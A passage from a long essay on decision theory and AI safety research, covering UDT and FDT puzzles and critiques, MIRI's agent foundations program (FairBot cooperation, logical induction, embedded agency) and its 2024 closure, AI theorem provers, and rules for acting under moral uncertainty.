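He also included a case that threatens one of the main arguments for UDT, that any sensible agent would choose to become a UDT agent if it could. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* describes a version with 99 agents that reason as UDT prescribes and one causal decision theorist. Each agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma with every other, and nobody knows which opponent is the causal decision theorist. Suppose two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get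 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

The 99 agents know that they will all make the same choice. If they defect, each scores 99. If they cooperate, each scores 2 × 98 = 196 against the others and nothing against the causal decision theorist, so they cooperate. The causal decision theorist defects against all of them and scores 3 × 99 = 297. If it reasoned as they do, it would cooperate too and score only 2 × 99 = 198, so it has a good reason not to change.

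Arbital gives two replies. First, an agent that reasons almost like the 99, but differently enough that its choice isn't tied to theirs, could also defect and score 297. That agent would do better than the causal decision theorist on Newcomb's problem, so the advantage comes from being different, not from the causal theory. Second, the contest may be unfair, because each of the 99 faces opponents that mirror its choice and the causal decision theorist does not. Arbital still concedes that such cases seem to refute the general claim that logical agents do well on a strictly wider class of fair problems.

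The first reply convincingly explains where the advantage comes from, but it doesn't restore the original argument. Dai pointed out that the situation is not symmetrical. One UDT agent among 99 causal decision theorists gains nothing, because everyone defects and scores 99. An agent that doesn't know whom it will meet therefore can't assume that UDT is safer.

### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who develops a theory of learning agents for AI safety, disagreed that most of these problems were "wide open". She thought they could all be reduced to two questions in her own work, which uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent unsure how the world behaves can consider a set of probability distributions instead of committing to one.

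One question was how such agents bargain. In a process that Kosoy called haggling, each agent first aims for the best result it could get, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members are asking for. In a prisoner's dilemma with three identical agents, all three cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, the other two may settle on cooperating while it defects. A causal decision theorist could therefore switch to haggling, choose to lower its demands slowly, and lose nothing by switching.

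Kosoy also argued that no decision theory can do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A rock can't swerve, so any sensible driver swerves to avoid it. Two drivers who follow the same ideal theory can at best toss a coin to decide who swerves, so the rock does better than either of them. Dai did not think the comparison removed the puzzle, because a rock has no decision theory, whereas a causal decision theorist has a considered reason not to switch theories.

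The other question was about what Kosoy called a monotonicity problem, a more serious difficulty in her theory of agents in a physical world. Taken at face value, the theory might require people to accept that experiences worse than death do not matter, and that among several copies of a person only the best-off count. She disliked this conclusion and hoped either to change the mathematics or to concede that humans are not agents of this kind.

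Dai answered that in philosophy an approach often looks close to a final solution until a new set of problems appears. He admitted that his scepticism had once failed him badly, when he paid little attention to a message from the inventor of Bitcoin, but he thought it had generally served him well. He also found it unsatisfying that Kosoy's agents start from subjective priors. Kosoy considered this unavoidable because no prior is best in every universe.

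Kosoy conceded the problems were open but maintained that her research supported UDT's basic intuition and many of its recommendations. While explaining haggling to Dai, she noticed that some of her earlier claims about it were wrong, including that haggling always leads to efficient outcomes. The correction is to her credit, but it also supports Dai's caution. Her strongest evidence concerns the tournament, where she could describe a mechanism. Her answers to several other problems still depended on how she would resolve the monotonicity problem.

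### Functional decision theory and its critics

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares of MIRI, is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would happen if that function gave one answer or another. The agent stays silent in prison because its clone runs the same function, and it doesn't take the $1,000 because a good predictor has already worked out the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as a single rule that needs no adjustment for each new problem.

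Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal and recommended major revisions. He objected to FDT's advice on blackmail. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers who predict well tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

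Schwarz also challenges the claim that FDT agents do better. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, anyone who sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts how much more often they see the million.

Even then they can do badly. In one of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, whereas a causal decision theorist would stay childless and have a better life.

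An engineer who wants agents to cooperate or resist blackmail could instead change what they care about. If the arrested woman cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, staying silent is never worse for her than confessing, and it is much better if the clone also stays silent. A person with enough pride will refuse a blackmailer under any decision theory. Schwarz concedes that such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That is less clear for software, which others can copy and inspect, as the seller's system had inspected the buyer's.

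His most serious objection is about mathematics. If FDT's function recommends taking only the closed box, then "FDT recommends taking both boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, like "7 is even". Mathematicians reason from false assumptions, but only to reach a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The false assumption would therefore imply both that the closed box is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general method for reasoning about such assumptions. Dai, one of the founders of this research, lists the same gap as an open problem.

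### From decision theory to metaphilosophy

Dai wrote the first essay behind his 2012 list in 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would use probabilities if minds could be copied. After UDT he mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy. In the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he explained that he was dissatisfied with his own solutions and kept finding more problems he did not know how to solve. He had also read academic work on anthropics and decision theory, and thought most of the people writing it were not trying very hard to find holes in their own ideas.

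A former philosophy graduate student agreed, but described an incentive to do the opposite. One of his professors had a cynical theory that authors who find an interesting flaw in their own argument should leave it out of the paper, because a reviewer who notices the flaw will see an easy reply to write and recommend publication in order to have a paper to reply to.

Kosoy drew the opposite lesson from similar work. She argued in the same discussion that a theory of agents is a better starting point than metaphilosophy, because researchers could use it to model agents that reason about philosophical questions. Researchers could then answer parts of metaphilosophy with those models, and she doubted that there was a general theory of the rest. In her view, philosophy is whatever currently lacks agreed criteria of success. Her plan would make work on one subproblem, the theory of agents, the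 route to philosophical competence, but it depends on finishing that theory, which has proved hard.

It is also unclear how to pass on the ability that produced UDT, though a programmer can give an AI the rule itself. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, from November 2025, Dai tries to identify the traits responsible for his successes so that other people could reproduce them. He describes his raw intelligence as good but not world-class, and says that part of the explanation for his successes still puzzles him.

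### Do strong feelings about a choice count as evidence?

DiGiovanni's 2026 argument against reasoning backwards from a favoured choice would change how researchers use all these puzzles. Someone who feels certain that the clones should stay silent is only claiming that the reasons for silence outweigh the reasons against it, so that feeling can't count as another reason for silence.

He applies this to the lesion and the clones. The reason to smoke seems to be that people should not choose an act merely because it would be good news. The reason to stay silent seems to be that the clone is certain to do the same. But neither prisoner can affect the other, so staying silent also looks like choosing an act because it would be good news. Defenders of FDT avoid the conflict by saying that the decision-maker is an algorithm and is therefore in both cells. DiGiovanni thinks they need a reason for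 this claim other than that it gives the answer they want.

A strong feeling might still be a sign of reasons that nobody has put into words yet. DiGiovanni replies that people should trust such feelings only if the feelings have a good record of being supported by reasons found later, and he has not seen anyone show that they do.

DiGiovanni extends the argument to other subjects. Many philosophers reject ethical theories on which an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Many also feel sure that they are not brains that formed by chance in empty space with false memories. He wants them to look for the reasons behind each conviction before using it to refute a theory, but he doesn't ask them to give up either one.

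If he is right, decision theory offers less feedback than Dai suggested in 2019, when he argued that a wrong rule soon gives a ridiculous answer to some other puzzle. A ridiculous answer would only prompt us to look for reasons. But some of the feedback comes from arithmetic. Anyone can calculate that a driver who continues with probability 0.53 averages less than one who continues with probability ⅔. In a variant of the counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the player would also have paid had it landed the other way. Players who pay either way always end up $9,900 richer, while players who refuse always get nothing.

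DiGiovanni suspects that his view also weakens most arguments that criticise a pattern of choices across several situations, including many arguments from guaranteed losses. These arguments show that something is wrong with the pattern without identifying a mistake in any single choice. A player who refuses to pay Omega could make the same defence, because handing over the $100 does not cause Omega to pay the $10,000, however the coin lands.

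## MIRI's agent foundations program

MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory, also ran the largest organised trial of the problem-first approach in AI safety. In 2014 it published a list of puzzles about reasoning and choice, and for most of the next ten years it paid mathematicians and computer scientists to work on them. The field is now known as agent foundations. The researchers proved striking theorems about some of the puzzles, but they never found a satisfactory account of what would happen if a program acted differently from the way it actually does. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024.

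### Becoming less confused before building

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the list, with six supporting papers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, group the problems under six headings:

- World-models. The standard theory of an ideal learner puts the learner outside the world it studies. How should a machine learn about a world that contains the machine, and find in its model the things its goals refer to?
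- Decision theory. A program in a given situation will do exactly one thing. What does it mean to ask what would happen if it did something else?
- Logical uncertainty. How confident should a reasoner be in a mathematical claim it has had no time to check?
- Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. How can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than itself, when it can't predict what the successor will do?
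- Error tolerance. How can people build an agent that lets them correct it? In a toy version, the agent should shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press.
- Value learning. How can a machine learn from examples what people want? One that had seen many happy people labelled "good" might build simple dolls that imitate happiness.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, that mattered specifically for making AI safe, and that people could not safely leave to AI. People can ask a capable machine for better approximations to probability theory because they know what probability theory is. Before probability theory existed, people could only have asked for "good ways to revise how confident you are", and would have had trouble judging the answer. This directly challenges the capacity-first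 approach, since it implies that people have to understand a problem before they can hand it over.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess opponent may do anything. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out every possible move and reply as a branching tree and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the whole tree, but programmers who understand the idea can say what a practical chess program is approximating, and therefore why they should expect it to play well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to find a comparable ideal solution for intelligence in general before anyone built a machine smarter than people.

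MIRI's researchers mostly avoided questions they could not hope to turn into mathematics. The agenda labels all its open problems "technical" except the question of what people should do when they are unsure what they ought to do. So the program tested the problem-first approach on a favourable selection of philosophical problems.

### Cooperation by proof

One early success concerned the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two programs play it once and can read each other's code. A programmer could submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both programmers do this, the programs cooperate, and neither programmer gains by submitting something else. But the arrangement is fragile, as Andrew Critch explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). If one programmer adds a comment to the code, the program behaves the same way,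 but the two no longer match and both defect.

Researchers at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 worked on a more robust solution. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, both FairBots cooperate." Suppose L is provable. Then a program that searches for proofs can prove both L and the fact that L is provable, and from these it can prove that both FairBots cooperate. Once the FairBots find that proof, they do cooperate. This reasoning shows that if L is provable, both cooperate,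 which is what L states, so it is a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the result in symbols. Let P stand for "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and □P for "P is provable". FairBot's code guarantees that □P → P, and by Löb's theorem, any formal system that can prove □P → P can also prove P.

No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would score higher. Bárász and colleagues corrected this with PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot's search for a proof could go on forever, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that lets programs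 with limited computing time cooperate too.

These results show that rational players can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if they are programs that can read each other's code. Many people had thought that rational players must defect. An AI could use the method today, because it is a short program and the researchers published working code. It would help less in the negotiation over $100 million. A prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, but the buyer's and seller's systems would have to choose among a hundred million possible divisions.

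### A market in mathematical statements

In 2016 mathematicians had a lot of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how prime numbers are distributed, but no proof. How confident should they have been?

Ordinary probability theory gives a useless answer to the question of how sure to be of a mathematical statement before working it out. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. In standard logic, a true mathematical statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a consistent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. The usual defence of probability theory is the Dutch book argument, which holds that a bookmaker can take money from people whose beliefs break the theory's rules. But a bookmaker can do this to anyone by knowing one mathematical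 fact that they don't.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) solves the problem by protecting the reasoner only from bookmakers with limited computing power. It describes a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow and reliable process, such as a community of mathematicians who check proofs, adds theorems to a public list. Each day, traders look at past and present prices and place orders.

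The paper describes a trader who knows some arithmetic and finds a share of "1 + 1 = 2" on sale for 90 cents. A share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. The trader buys four of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, and pays

4 × $0.90 − 3 × $0.05 − 1 × $0.98 = $2.47.

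The four shares will bring in $4. The trader will owe nothing on the false statement and at most $1 on Goldbach's conjecture, so the trader will end up at least 53 cents ahead.

A trader *exploits* the market only if its losses can never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit, so a single profit like this is harmless. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses in every possible world still consistent with the theorems proved so far. They define a logical inductor as a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out each day's orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

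### What follows from one rule

Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the prices lacked some desirable property. The simplest case involves a list of true statements that are easy to write down but take a very long time to prove. Suppose the market keeps pricing them below 95 cents. A trader can buy one, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and buy another, never holding more than one unproved share. This trader gains at least 5 cents each time and risks less than a dollar. Since the market is unexploitable, the prices must eventually approach $1, and they do so before the proofs arrive. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the reasoner outpacing the process that supplies its theorems.

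A similar argument applies to facts with no visible pattern. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If the price stayed lower, a trader could profit by buying repeatedly, because about one bet in ten would win.

Another trader keeps the price of a statement that nobody can disprove from sinking towards zero. If the price did sink that way, the trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, one at 25 cents or less, one at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares would grow without limit, and all of them would pay if the statement turned out to be true.

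Statements about the market itself are harder to price, such as "This statement's price is below 50 cents." At 40 cents the statement is true, so traders should buy, but at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring that orders change smoothly with prices. A trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. They use the same idea to build a logical inductor, since for any trader there are prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader can gain almost nothing.

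Nobody had said what would count as a solution to logical uncertainty, so to judge their answer, MIRI's researchers collected 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had asked for since about 1950. They designed the algorithm to meet only two of them, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and ten more turned out to follow. Dai gave the same kind of argument for UDT, that a rule which solves many problems at once is unlikely to do so by accident, but here the solutions are theorems. Three of the remaining properties fail, and one of those is provably incompatible with others on the list.

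Logical induction also offers one of the clearest general lessons in this subject. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to justify ordinary probability in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weakening the test for people who don't know all of logic, but he didn't find a satisfactory way to do so. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that any solution would need a theory of how much computation a problem takes. Garrabrant and colleagues combined these ideas with a machine-learning technique that treats beliefs as market prices. In 2023 Oesterheld, Conitzer and Abram Demski, a member of MIRI's team, adapted the result from beliefs to choices. Their agent keeps testing rival pieces of advice and drops those whose results fall short of what was promised.

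However, the algorithm is useless as a tool. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the paper gives no useful estimate of how long that takes. One could replace all the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm also has no way to concentrate on the question its user needs answered. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run but which inspired practical methods that consult many experts and give more weight to the accurate ones. They hoped that logical induction would also inspire practical methods.

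### Five dollars or ten

Decision theorists hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would also explain how a program should reason about choices it will not make. This is still unsolved, and it is the gap Schwarz found in functional decision theory. Researchers call it the problem of logical counterfactuals.

*Embedded Agency* (2018), a series of illustrated essays by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, shows the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent looks for proofs about what it will get and takes whichever bill it has proved to be worth more. Suppose it finds a proof of this sentence: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." It then takes the $5. The first half of the sentence is true, and so is the second, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the sentence is provable, it is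 true. By Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, the sentence is therefore provable, and an agent that finds this proof first will take the $5 instead of the $10.

A logical inductor doesn't fix this. The agent could use the market to estimate what it would get if it took the $10, but the market has to cancel those bets when the agent takes the $5. If the market initially prices the $10 as worthless, the agent never takes it, every bet is cancelled, and traders who know better can't make money by correcting the price. The agent could occasionally choose at random, but in Newcomb's problem a predictor may treat a random choice differently from a deliberate one, and the agent would then learn the wrong payoffs for deliberate choices.

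Human mathematicians handle such questions fairly well. When asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, they mention a particular kind of equation that would then have to exist, rather than answering "everything". Garrabrant and colleagues include reasonable answers of this kind in their list of 17 properties, and describe their own algorithm's success on this property as "interesting but unclear".

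### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* also explained why the puzzles on MIRI's list belong together. Demski and Garrabrant compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside its world. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in it can change how he thinks. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to understand and is too small to hold a complete map of it. She is made of the same materials as everything else, so other people can predict, copy, damage or improve her. Most formal theories of rational agents describe Alexei, but any real AI is in Emmy's position.

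Demski and Garrabrant trace four groups of problems to this difference: how Emmy can choose, how she can model a world larger than herself, how she can trust a smarter successor, and how she can keep her own parts from working against her. The essays prove no major theorem and leave most of the problems unsolved. But an AI could learn from their diagnosis to ask whether a theory of rationality assumes an agent outside the world, even when Demski and Garrabrant never considered that theory.

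Garrabrant's 2021 theory of finite factored sets follows up on one part of the diagnosis. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had shown how to infer causes from statistics, but his methods begin with a given list of variables. With only two correlated variables, they can't determine which came first. Garrabrant's theory also considers variables that one can define from the data.

Suppose Ann writes down a 1 or a 0, and Bob then copies it or flips it. An observer who sees only the two columns of digits finds these frequencies:

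| Ann's digit | Bob's digit | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 9% |

The digits are correlated, but the observer can define a third variable, whether they match. Ann writes 0 in 10 percent of cases and the digits match in 10 percent. Both happen in 1 percent, which is 10 percent of 10 percent, so Ann's digit and the match are independent. Bob's digit isn't independent of either. Unless this is a coincidence, the best explanation is that Ann's digit and the match arose separately and that Bob's digit depends on both. In Garrabrant's theory, one variable comes before another if everything that determines the first also helps determine the second. Ann's digit therefore comes before Bob's.

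This settles a question about inference that matters for agents like Emmy, because their world contains many variables that are partly defined in terms of one another. Garrabrant hoped it would also help with logical counterfactuals. So far it has clarified what it means for one fact to depend on another, but it hasn't provided a rule for working out what the agent would get if it took the $10.

### How the program ended

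MIRI had begun to shift its attention long before it closed the team. In July 2016, shortly before logical induction appeared, *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which would take about half of the researchers' time. In 2017 MIRI began a separate push that involved more engineering, and it kept most of its new research private. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The phrase does not apply to agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale, though people sometimes quote it as a verdict on all of MIRI's research.

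In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. Harlan Stewart, who took over its newsletter, explained that its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI.

MIRI (2024) reported in its June newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work", but Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, doubted that such research would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes", given how quickly AI was advancing. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or acting as its legal sponsor while it raised its own money, before deciding that it was best to part.

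That August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions about the closure, followed by job and grant applications, had used up much of his research time that year. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with the same work, so he asked readers to fund it by subscription. He planned to concentrate on "tiling", the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve its important properties. Copying is easy, he explains, but it is hard to trust something at least as intelligent as oneself on general principles, without being able to predict it in detail. This problem is Vingean reflection from the 2014 list, and Demski now wanted to use it to work out when people can trust AI as well as when AI systems can trust one another.

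He also thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research, because outsiders cannot criticise work they cannot read, although he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He intended to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public. The other members of the team also left to work independently. One supporter had drafted an open letter against the closure but dropped it after talking to them. The supporter concluded that they would be better off setting their own agenda than staying in an organisation that had little hope for their work.

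### Did it fail or run out of time?

The unsolved problems are the best evidence that the approach failed. A theory of logical counterfactuals was on the agenda in 2014, and good mathematicians worked on it for years without finding one. By 2024 MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, had both concluded from their experience that people at their present level of intelligence should not try to align smarter machines, and should first find ways to make people smarter. The sponsors of the largest trial of the problem-first approach had thus come to favour something close to the capacity-first approach, applied to humans. But they were judging whether anyone could make AI safe in the years available. Nobody has run a capacity-first program of similar size, so we can't tell whether one would have done better on the same problems.

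MIRI said it closed the team for lack of time. This is believable, since in late 2023 its researchers' median estimate was nine years until human-level general AI, and pure mathematics often takes decades to become useful. But time was probably not the only reason. Soares and Fallenstein had originally expected their problems to be worth solving whether advanced AI was ten years away or a hundred. A reader of the June newsletter also asked why MIRI, if it wanted a long pause in AI development, would stop paying for research that people could finish during the pause. A MIRI employee who was glad the agent foundations field existed replied that MIRI still funded some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in this field in particular.

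Others at MIRI count the program as a success. In a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraising appeal, one employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time". The employee said that many of the team's ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency, whereas an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. The employee was defending past spending to possible donors and so was not neutral, but freely admitted the later failure. The theorems are better evidence, because anyone can check them. They clearly count as success by the 2014 standard, which was to become less confused before building. The 2024 standard was whether the work would make AI safe before the most dangerous systems arrived, and an algorithm that no one can use in practice was never likely to meet it.

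The program probably succeeded at part of its original task, and its sponsors probably then needed something else. The pattern of its successes matters more for choosing between the two approaches. Löb's theorem was almost sixty years old when researchers used it to prove that FairBots cooperate, and Dutch book arguments were about ninety years old when they led to logical induction. In both cases, progress came when someone found a definition that made an old tool apply. With logical counterfactuals, researchers had the tools and many examples of wrong answers, but no such definition.

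### Could AI provers revive it?

AI that can prove theorems might let a small team of mathematicians do more. The idea became popular in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One agent foundations researcher argued then that a good proof assistant could "supercharge" the field and perhaps determine whether it succeeds. The researcher admitted that much of the work is a search for the right way to state a problem. But researchers have to prove things about a definition before they know whether it is any good, so faster proofs should speed up that search.

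A stronger version of the argument appeared in 2026. It was based on the prediction that AI would be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, well before it could take over AI research, which forecasters expected in 2028. In between, people would be able to prove things about AI faster than they could build more powerful versions. They would waste this period unless they had already prepared tools for turning questions about safety into precise statements.

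Critics mostly doubted that better provers would make AI much safer. One argued that machine answers to questions people can already state precisely would rarely be of much use, because the hard part is turning a philosophical or scientific problem into a mathematical one. Another pointed out that a machine could be superhuman at proving the statements people give it and still be bad at inventing useful concepts. The author conceded that some questions are too far from any formal statement for provers to help, but argued that getting proofs easily would still let people discard bad definitions quickly. For example, a moral philosopher could check a theory's implications almost at once, and a game theorist could find the stable outcomes of nearly any game.

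"Logical Induction" gives some idea of who is right. Its appendix has nearly fifty pages of proofs, and a good prover could probably have saved months of work on them. The prover could also have shown within hours that a rival definition failed. But the definition itself fits in one sentence, and people had been looking for something like it since 1967.

People who have tried this report modest results. In 2026 a researcher working on the theory of agents said that a colleague gave problems to language models at least once a day. The models were best at finding known results relevant to a question, and sometimes combined a few into a conceptually simple but technically dense proof. On anything new, they were "almost always useless", producing relevant words that made no sense together. He was still testing that year's newest models, which were better at what earlier models could already do,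 and had not decided whether they were any better at new theory. Neither he nor the advocates of AI provers cited a result in agent foundations that an AI prover had produced.

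## Moral uncertainty: acting before ethics is settled

Moral uncertainty was the only open problem that MIRI did not call technical in its agenda, but philosophers have worked out several exact rules for acting under it. Such a rule looks like a shortcut to anyone building AI, because an AI may have to act before people settle their long-running arguments about what they owe to animals and future generations. If the AI could combine the views that might be right, it would not need to know which one is right.

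In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the best-known rule and examine its rivals. They could find only one other modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the subject at length. Catholic theologians had debated a similar question centuries earlier, and Pascal joined that debate in his *Provincial Letters* (1657).

### Following the likeliest theory

Suppose an AI buys food for a group of hospitals and can save money by ordering eggs from caged hens. It is 60 percent confident that only human welfare matters and 40 percent confident that the welfare of hens matters too. Under the simplest rule, the AI acts on the view it is most confident in, so it orders the eggs.

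MacAskill and colleagues show that the results of this rule depend on how one counts theories. In their example, Tracy is 2 percent confident in utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest total wellbeing. She divides the other 98 percent equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism, which each give slightly different amounts of extra weight to people who are badly off. Utilitarianism is her most likely single theory, because each version of prioritarianism gets only 1 percent. Under the rule, she should therefore follow utilitarianism even when doing so is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

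Tracy could instead choose the act most likely to be right. That solves her problem, but it still ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, describes a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug for three patients, a human called Greg and two chimpanzees. She thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing and to count as much as human welfare. The whole dose would cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If she splits it, Greg will be 99 percent cured and each chimpanzee half cured.

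If a full cure is worth 100, giving Greg the whole dose is worth 100 on either view. Giving it all to the chimpanzees is worth 0 or 200, depending on the view, for an average of 100. Splitting it is worth 99 or 199, for an average of 149. Susan should surely split the dose, even though she is certain that this is slightly wrong, because on one view it is best to give it all to Greg and on the other it is best to give it all to the chimpanzees. She would never split it if she always chose the act most likely to be right.

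### Averaging over moral theories

Susan's averages follow the rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend, which is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The rule multiplies each theory's score W by the credence c in that theory and adds up the results:

E = c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + c₃W₃ + …

Suppose that ordering the eggs scores +1 if only humans matter, because the hospitals save money, and −10 if hens matter too. Refusing scores 0 on both views. The expected choiceworthiness of ordering is

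0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4,

so the AI refuses, although it thinks that ordering is probably right.

The main argument for the rule is that people already treat other kinds of uncertainty this way. Sophie, for example, believes that it is wrong to eat a creature that counts as a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens do. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a scientific question, or about which experiences make a creature a person, which is an ethical one. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. People can also bet sensibly on a digit of π they haven't worked out, even though that digit could not have been different. So the rule can apply to moral truths even if they, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise.

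The credences still have to come from moral philosophy. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that failing to give to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even if giving is never wrong, a slight chance that Singer is right may not oblige someone to give, because people may also have good reasons to spend money on themselves and their families. Using an estimate that $3,200 saves a child's life, they roughly calculate that someone at least 10 percent confident in Singer's conclusion should give, while someone less than 1 percent confident could perhaps keep the money. An AI would have to do some ethics to work out how confident it should be, though less than it would need to settle ethics.

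### The problem of scale

The AI refused the eggs because of the −10. If the view that hens matter scored the order at −1 instead, the total would be

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2,

and the AI would buy them. The break-even score is −1.5. Yet someone who was certain that hens matter could divide all their scores by ten without changing a single choice, just as a recipe works equally well in grams or ounces. The scores show how the wrongs recognized by one theory compare with one another. They don't show how those wrongs compare with the benefits recognized by a different theory.

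Finding something on which two theories agree is not always enough to fix the exchange rate between them. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but the exchange rate this gives depends on whose lives one considers. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Annie and Betty will each live nine more years if they get a drug. For a utilitarian, saving Betty as well as Annie adds 9 units. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. If Betty is 16, saving her adds √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian ones. If she is 64, saving her adds only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 17 utilitarian ones.

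The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options on every theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. This gives too much influence to theories that put nearly everything into one of two categories. Suppose Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has a 1 percent credence in a theory on which all lies are absolutely wrong, and the rest of her credence is in utilitarianism, on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. If Lockhart's rule covers all the choices she could ever face, it treats the lie on the first theory as being as bad as that outcome on utilitarianism. She then has to tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory is only one in a hundred million.

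MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend variance normalization for theories that have no common scale. For each theory, one subtracts the average score of all the options and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

normalized score = (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

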